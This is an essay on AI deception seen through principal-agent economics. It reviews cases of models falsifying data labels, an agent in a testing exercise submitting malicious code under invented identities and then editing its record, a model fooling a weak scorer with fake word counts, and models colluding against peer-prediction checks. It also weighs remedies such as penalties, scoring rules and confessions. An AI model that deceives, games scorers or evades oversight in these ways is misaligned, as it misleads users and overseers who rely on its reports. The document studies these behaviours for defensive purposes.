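Apollo ran the experiment closest to the case of the vault owner who wanted to know what a plan would do to her diamond. It gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Apollo also ran a version in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34.

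The explanation in the prompt clearly made a difference, but it could have done so in more than one way. Astra may not have thought about the harm until the prompt described it, in which case it had no expectation to conceal. Or it may have expected the harm all along and become more careful once the prompt showed that somebody cared about it. To find out which, Apollo would have had to ask Astra beforehand what it thought false labels would lead to. The evidence shows only that Astra hid an action, the falsification itself.

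AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes an accident in its own testing that had effects outside the laboratory. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

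The edit covered a hidden action with a false record. The proposed code is different, because the maintainers could read all of it. They still had to work out what it would do once they accepted it, which the agent had reason to know because it had chosen the code for that purpose. This is close to a plan whose commands are visible but whose consequences are not. However, the agent's principal was AISI, not the maintainers, and AISI had the complete record of the runs. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI missed it until an alarm about network traffic on 28 July, because it had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran.

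The consequences of a plan can also depend on what the agent will do later. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) has a separate category for promises that a model doesn't intend to keep, such as those of CICERO, an AI system that betrayed its allies in the board game Diplomacy. An honest account of the world wouldn't help someone deceived this way, because she needs to know what the agent intends.

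Researchers could adapt the MASK benchmark's method to test whether a model conceals the harm it expects from a plan. They would give the model a set of proposals for a simulated company, some of which would damage something the manager cares about, and ask for a neutral forecast of each. In a fresh conversation, the model would recommend one to the manager and be rewarded if it was approved. If the recommendation left out harm the model had forecast, the model may have concealed it. The researchers would need to count omissions as well as false statements, since an adviser can easily win approval for a bad plan without saying anything untrue.

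### Which asymmetry each case shows

| Case | What the model had | What it reported | What the other party lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trader | The inside tip | Nothing about the tip | Hidden action: the use of the tip |
| MASK's private facts | Facts in its instructions | A false story | Hidden information, but only from the user |
| Missing file | A failed search, and a file it wrote itself | A successful download | Hidden information about the file, and the hidden action of faking it |
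| Recognised test | Signs of a test, noted in its reasoning | Usually nothing, as nobody asked | Hidden type: how it behaves elsewhere |
| Falsified labels | The labels it had changed | Sometimes a repetition of the false claim | Hidden action |
| Edited activity | Its own earlier activity | A harmless-looking record | Hidden action |
| Malicious code | The purpose of the code | A harmless contribution | Hidden information about consequences, from outsiders |

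In most of these cases the model hid something it had done, and a complete log would have exposed it. This may reflect how researchers choose their tests more than how models behave. Researchers need to know the truth to recognise a lie, and recording an agent's actions is easier than finding a fact that the agent has discovered and they have not. If a model correctly worked out that a plan would fail and kept quiet, there would be nothing in the log to check.

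### Error, role-play, habit or intent

Each of these cases could have an explanation other than an intention to mislead. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception from hallucination by whether the behaviour is strategic, which researchers can't determine from a single false statement.

Shkolnikov uses a system that flips two coins to show the danger of counting errors as lies. One coin decides whether the system trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits to doing so. The flips are independent, yet a quarter of the time the system trades on inside information and then denies it. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so it can score the true answer much higher and still write a false one. Shkolnikov therefore proposes comparing the scores that a model gives to the true and false answers before it picks one. Researchers should also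 check for falsehoods in both directions. If a trader denies using a tip in 60 of 100 trades where it used one, and claims to have used a tip in 60 of 100 trades where it didn't, it is merely unreliable. If it makes that false confession in only five trades, its errors are mostly the kind that benefit it.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. It would be a mistake to call this a lie just because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations.

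Smith and colleagues also suspect that many apparent lies are role-play. In one MASK example, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini's reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene. When the researchers asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Role-play would also explain why GPT-4o admitted its lies so readily, since an actor will admit that his lines were untrue. The same doubt applies to Scheurer's trader. Changing its instructions from permissive to strongly discouraging greatly changed how often it made the illegal trade, which Shkolnikov takes as a sign that the prompt supplied the role and its objective.

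A model may also be repeating a pattern from its training. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what she believes. Guo and colleagues similarly attribute their agents' false reports to a trained habit of giving complete, helpful-looking answers, which an error message from a tool does little to override. Their results fit this explanation, because failures went unreported more often when agents had to answer in a fixed format. For one model, removing that requirement cut unreported failures from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent of runs. If so, the false reports resemble deceptive inflation, which requires only that the model aim to look good to the person who gives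 the reward.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would favour it over intent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ask about the fact neutrally in the same conversation | The model gives the same false answer |
| Role-play | Make the setting more realistic | False reports become rarer |
| Imitation of training text | Tell the model that its reader already has the full log | It repeats the falsehood, which can no longer mislead anyone |
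| Rewarded optimism | Make an admission of failure the more useful answer | It still claims success |

The last two tests might not rule out either imitation or rewarded optimism. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training. A habit copied from text should appear before people start rewarding the model's answers, while rewarded optimism should appear only afterwards.

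Shkolnikov ran tests of this kind on two families of models. In some cases, behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would make it deceptive. In others, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for the misleading answer, as one would expect if the model were trying to mislead. He doesn't conclude that the models originated this aim, since it could have come from the prompt or from training. Where the aim came from matters for assigning blame, but the user who receives a fake file is equally badly off either way.

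All of these tests rely on the model believing what the researchers tell it about its reader, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe them. In AISI's incident, though, the maintainers were real people. The agent changed its record after someone challenged it, which looks more like an attempt to influence what the maintainers believed than like the dog's whining. But AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, so it may still have been playing a part.

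## Which remedies work when the fact may never come to light

The maintainers who received malicious code in AISI's exercise could have known the agent's goals and had a log of all its actions, and still not have realised what the code would do. The dam's owner is in a similar position. Economists usually address hidden type by screening, in which the principal offers several contracts and learns about the agent from the one he picks, and hidden action by monitoring. But the owner already knows that the operator gains 3 from a full reservoir, and she can already watch the sluice. Offering several contracts can also reveal what an agent has seen, as in Production Game VII, but only if that fact changes what he stands to gain, which the gauge reading does not.

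### How large a penalty must be

The owner could penalise the operator for reporting that a cracked dam is sound. In the example so far, a cracked dam bursts when filled, so she would always find out. Suppose instead that a crack can take decades to open, and that she discovers it in time to punish him with probability *q*. He gains 3 from his boats by lying and expects to lose *q* times the penalty. If he is risk-neutral, only a penalty above 3/*q* will deter him.

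| Probability that she discovers the crack | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0 | No penalty is enough |

If nobody mistakes a sound wall for a cracked one, an honest operator never pays the penalty, so threatening a larger one costs the owner nothing. Rasmusen uses this in his production games, where an agent who produces the wrong output for his contract is boiled in oil. But real operators can lose only a limited amount. If this one has 20 to lose, no threat will deter him once *q* falls below 0.15.

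The owner can raise *q* by hiring an inspector. Suppose he charges 5 and never misses a crack. With a penalty of 30, she needs to check only slightly more than one in ten of the dams the operator calls sound, at a cost of about 0.4 a season. But if no inspector could recognise the crack, *q* stays at 0 however much she spends.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

A penalty works well when the agent is certain of the fact. Often he knows only that it is likely, and the principal wants to know how likely. A scoring rule sets a payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if the agent expects to earn most by reporting the probability he believes.

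Suppose the operator believes that the dam is sound with probability *p*, and reports *r*. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, give the quadratic rule as an example. It pays him

- 2*r* − *r*² − (1 − *r*)² if the dam turns out to be sound, and
- 2(1 − *r*) − *r*² − (1 − *r*)² if it turns out to be cracked.

He expects the first payment with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. Multiplying out and collecting terms, his expected payment is

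*p*² + (1 − *p*)² − 2(*r* − *p*)².

His report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and negative otherwise, so he does best by reporting truthfully. If he is 70 per cent sure that the dam is sound, he expects 0.58 from reporting 70 per cent, 0.50 from reporting 50 per cent and 0.40 from reporting 100 per cent.

This proof assumes that the operator cares only about the payment. The owner fills the reservoir if the chance that the dam is sound is at least 10 in 11. An operator whose boats earn him 3 when the reservoir is filled might put that chance at 90 per cent. He could then get her to fill it by exaggerating by less than one percentage point, which costs him almost nothing under the rule. She can prevent this by charging him 3 whenever she fills the reservoir, but only because she knows exactly what his boats earn.

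The rule also requires somebody to see the outcome. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) studies a principal who cannot observe how an agent investigates a question or what he finds, but can eventually tie his pay to the truth. She can get him to learn exactly what she wants and report it honestly. If he is risk-neutral and she can impose large enough penalties, this costs her no more than if she had watched him investigate. Whitmeyer and Zhang contrast this with Holmstrom's model of hidden effort, where the principal cannot induce some levels of effort. But they call the situation "hopeless" if the agent is her only source of information about the fact.

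The owner doesn't always need to see the outcome of every decision. In the earlier example, the dam bursts at once if it is cracked, and the operator drains it every time so that he can sell gravel. The owner can pay him slightly more than 3 whenever a full reservoir holds. If the dam is sound, he now prefers to fill it. If it is cracked, filling it earns him nothing, so he drains it and sells the gravel. The bonus costs her about 2.4 on average, so she keeps 5.6 of the 8 that the reading is worth, even though she never learns whether any drained dam was cracked.

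### Tests that are sometimes wrong

The owner may never learn the truth but still have some evidence of it. When she could base pay only on the report, she could at best leave the operator who has boats indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Suppose she can now test the wall herself, and pays him a bonus only when he reports a crack and the test also shows one. The test is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the wall is cracked.

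With a bonus of 5, an operator who has seen a crack expects 3.5 from reporting it, which is more than his boats would bring him. An operator who has seen a sound reading expects only 1.5 from inventing a crack, so he prefers to tell the truth and rent out his boats. Any bonus between about 4.3 and 10 has this effect. A bonus of 5 costs her 0.7 on average, so she keeps 7.3. A test that is right only 51 per cent of the time still works in principle, but the bonus then has to lie between about 5.9 and 6.1.

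Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, gives the general result. If the fact has only two possible values, any test that is even slightly informative lets the principal induce any investigation the agent can carry out. An uninformative test gives him no reason to investigate. The noisier the test, the larger the payment must be. When the operator without boats had to climb down a shaft to read the gauge, a bonus for agreeing with the owner's impression of the wall had to exceed 12.5 if her impression was right 70 per cent of the time, 25 if it was right 60 per cent of the time, and 250 at 51 per cent. An agent she cannot fine will also collect some of these bonuses by luck.

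With three or more possible facts, a test can be informative and still not be enough. Suppose a dam may be sound, cracked or leaking. Suppose also that leaking dams pass the test exactly as often as an even mixture of sound and cracked ones. An operator who has seen the leak then expects the same test results as one who thinks the dam is equally likely to be sound or cracked, so no payment based on the test can distinguish between the two operators.

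Xia also assumes that the agent can learn the test result only by learning about the fact. This assumption fails for the operator who overheard the owner's opinion of the wall, and for the human simulator, which learns to predict the judges' labels directly. A noisy check on a model's answers is useful only as long as predicting the truth is easier for the model than predicting the check's mistakes.

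If the principal's own evidence is too subjective to write into a contract, she can tie the agent's pay to her decision. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the example of baseball scouts, who earn a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team. By then the club has evaluated the player itself, so its decision is based partly on independent evidence. But the bonus gives the club a reason to reject a good player to avoid paying it, and such a contract may not be able to induce some kinds of investigation.

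### Evidence that the agent can show but not fake

Sometimes the agent can prove what he saw. Suppose the operator who sells gravel can show the owner an unforgeable, dated photograph of the dial, and she now decides whether to fill the reservoir. If he has seen a crack, he shows her the photograph, because he wants her to drain. If he shows her nothing, she infers that the dam is sound and fills the reservoir. This is the unravelling argument from Rasmusen's example of the number between 0 and 10, and it gives her the full 8 without any payment.

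Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument breaks down if the agent may have nothing to disclose. Suppose the dial is too fogged to read with probability *u*, and the operator can't prove that it was. He can then get a sound reading and claim the dial was fogged. When he says it was fogged, the chance of a crack is 0.2*u* / (0.8 + 0.2*u*), because he would have shown her a photograph of any crack he had seen. If *u* is below 0.4, this chance is less than 1 in 11 and she fills the reservoir, sometimes behind a cracked dam. If *u* is above 0.4, she drains it, so he can hide every sound reading.

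| Chance that the dial is fogged | Owner's result with an honest operator | Owner's result with the gravel seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |

Even a small chance that the agent doesn't know the fact lets him sometimes withhold it when he does. In Rasmusen's example, if there is a 1% chance that the agent doesn't know the number, he can keep quiet about any number below about 0.9.

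Ignorance is nearly always a plausible excuse for a language model, because models often miss information in front of them. If an agent reports that it "could not confirm" that a backup was intact, the user can't infer that it saw the backup was corrupt. She could make the excuse less plausible by requiring the agent to open the log and quote the relevant line. This works for facts stated in a document, but not for a conclusion that the model may or may not have drawn from it.

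### Letting the agent decide

The principal can also stop asking for the fact and let the agent act on it. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that this is often better than asking a biased agent for advice, because advice loses detail when the principal has reason to doubt it. The table compares the two arrangements for the operator who wants the water deeper than the owner does.

| Operator's bias (metres) | Owner's loss if she acts on his advice | Owner's loss if he sets the level |
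|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 9 |

(The last column assumes that the wall is high enough for him to overshoot every time.)

Delegating becomes worse than ignoring him once his bias exceeds about 2.9 metres. Even then, she can leave him some control. With a bias of 3 metres, she can let him choose any level up to 7 metres. He still overshoots when the best level is low, but the ceiling limits his choice when the best level is high, and her expected loss falls to 5.4. She can enforce the ceiling without knowing anything about the gauge, just as a developer can limit which actions an AI agent may take without knowing what it has observed.

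Unlike most of these remedies, delegation works even if nobody ever discovers the fact. But the agent's goals must be close to the principal's, and she must know how close they are. The operator who gains 3 from every full reservoir would fill cracked dams too, so letting him decide would give her −12. The vault's overseer can't leave the decision to the planner either, because the planner's goal is good footage. Delegation therefore turns the problem back into one of hidden type. It also leaves the principal ignorant of the fact, which matters if she needs it for another decision, such as whether to let people build houses below the dam.

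### Repairs that the customer can't judge

People often buy services from experts who know better than they do what is needed. For example, a car owner may never learn whether her car needed the major repair her mechanic recommended. Economists call such services credence goods and have studied two protections for the customer. Under liability, the mechanic must fix the problem, so the car has to run when she collects it. Under verifiability, she can see which repair he did, so he can't charge for a major repair and do a minor one.

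In theory, either liability or verifiability leads to the right repair. Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and a major one costs him 6. Under liability he can't do just a minor repair on a car that needs a major one, and he has no reason to spend 6 when 2 would do. He may still charge for a major repair he didn't do, which overcharges the customer but wastes no work. Under verifiability he can post prices of 5 and 9. He then makes 3 on either repair, so he has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

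Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions in an experiment with 936 participants. Liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, whereas verifiability had at best a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference, as theory predicted. Competition between sellers lowered prices and maximized trade, but did not make the market more efficient when sellers were free to leave the problem unsolved.

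Verifiability is a form of monitoring, since it shows the customer what the mechanic did but not what was wrong with the car. Its weak effect suggests that observing an expert's actions protects people less than theory predicts, even when prices could in principle remove his reason to mislead them. Liability worked although the customer never learned the diagnosis, but it requires a result she can recognise, such as a car that runs. A software company could similarly hold the supplier of an AI reviewer liable if the reviewer passes code that later fails. In the vault, however, a false picture makes the failure look like a success.

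### Comparing several agents' reports

If several agents have observed the same fact, the principal can check their reports against one another, a method called peer prediction. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) explains it with a plumber whose customers review him. There is an 80 per cent chance that he is good, in which case he satisfies 90 per cent of his customers. If he is bad, he satisfies 15 per cent. A customer is paid $1.54 if she and another customer both leave good reviews, $2.62 if both leave bad ones, and nothing if their reviews differ.

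Alice's own experience changes what she expects the other customer to say.

| Alice's experience | Chance that the other customer was satisfied | Expected pay for a good review | Expected pay for a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 87% | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | 39% | $0.60 | $1.60 |

If the other customer is honest, honesty earns Alice $1 more in either case, and nobody needs to know what kind of plumber he is. But if all the customers agree to write bad reviews, each earns $2.62 every time, while honesty earns about $1.40 on average. Jurca and Faltings had found earlier that every such scheme with two possible reports and a single comparison has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more than the honest one.

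Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each review with at least four others and paying the reviewer more when it matches all but one of them. Even a good plumber, for example, sometimes does bad work, so perfect agreement suggests that the customers may have coordinated. Other designs reduce the reward for coordinating. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), there is still an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same uninformative report, but no one after the first person is paid for it. Jurca and Faltings point out that no design can help if a single agent controls all the reviewers' accounts.

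Agents can also drift into useless agreement without planning to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers agents, such as essay graders, who see fine differences in quality but can report only "high" or "low", and who are paid for agreeing. If graders say "high" slightly more often than "low", a grader with a borderline essay can expect to earn more by saying "high" too. This makes "high" even more common, until everyone says it about every essay.

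The method is of little use to the dam's owner, who has only one operator. She could hire a second operator with boats, give him his own gauge, fill the reservoir only when both say "sound", and fine them both when they disagree. Each operator would then do best to report honestly if the other does. But if both always say "sound", each gains 3 every season, compared with an average of 2.4 if both are honest, so they have good reason to collude.

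### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely model A's answer is, first without help and then after reading model B's answer. Model B scores well if its answer raised the estimate. For example, if the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, model B scores log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, model B scores about −0.7.

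Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring was about a sixtieth of the Llama model's size and neither model was given the right answers. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked less well. When the models it judged were 5 to 20 times larger and were trying to deceive it, its verdicts were worse than guessing.

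The correlation between scores and accuracy across groups of questions was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious weakness for eliciting hidden facts, because a worked solution contains steps that help predict other solutions, whereas a bare fact about the world may not.

The theory guarantees that no model gains by being the only one to deceive, but it doesn't cover collusion. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the models were deceptive. With a smaller expert, a model generally did better by being honest, even when the other three were deceptive. The deceptive models had been instructed to deceive but had not agreed on a story, so models that could coordinate might do more damage.

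Copies of one model may coordinate without communicating, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. The theorems also assume that each model has one private answer, which it either reports or distorts. A model in the vault might have two answers, one about what happened to the diamond and one about what people would conclude from the footage. If all the models report the second, their answers will predict one another very well. Peer prediction therefore needs models with independent errors, and enough of them must already report the first.

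### Rewarding a model for confessing

A developer with only one model can ask it to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave its usual answer and then, on request, a separate confession. In the confession, the model listed the instructions the answer should have followed, stated whether the answer had followed each one, and noted anything it was unsure about. A second model scored the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession affected the reward for the original answer, so the model could cheat on a task, admit it, and be rewarded for both.

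Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and didn't admit it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must have been higher. OpenAI found that most of the failures to confess came from real confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

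The model that scored the confessions didn't have the right answers either, so it is not obvious why the first model didn't learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest confession is usually easier to produce and check than a convincing lie. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50 per cent chance. Training then favours the trick. But if the scorer accepts a lie in the confession 50 per cent of the time and a true confession more often, training favours admitting the trick.

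In one test, a model was trained to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, using a scorer that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the scorer by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same scorer judged the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. Once a confession identified a particular sentence, the scorer could easily check the claim.

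Most of these confessions concern hidden action, since the model reports what it did and whether that broke a rule. The same method could reveal some hidden information. If a sub-agent has seen a log line showing that a backup is corrupt, it can confess by quoting the line, and the scorer can look it up. A software flaw may take weeks to find but only minutes to confirm once someone points it out. Confessing facts like these makes their discovery likely, which raises *q* in the penalty calculation.

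Confessions may work less well when a fact remains hard to check even after someone has pointed it out. If the reporter in the vault example confesses that the diamond is gone, the scorer still sees a diamond in the footage and may give a human simulator the higher reward. OpenAI calls the ease of honesty a key assumption, which would fail here. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer the confession's questions honestly but omit something nobody thought to ask about.

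The arrangement also depends on the developer keeping her promise. OpenAI doesn't lower a model's reward for confessing, but it hopes to use confessions to diagnose bad behaviour during training. Such a diagnosis is useful mainly because developers can then train the behaviour away. A model that cares only about its reward on the current task has no reason to mind this. A model that wants to keep its present goals has the same reason to keep quiet as Arrow's factory managers, who expected honesty to bring them harder targets.
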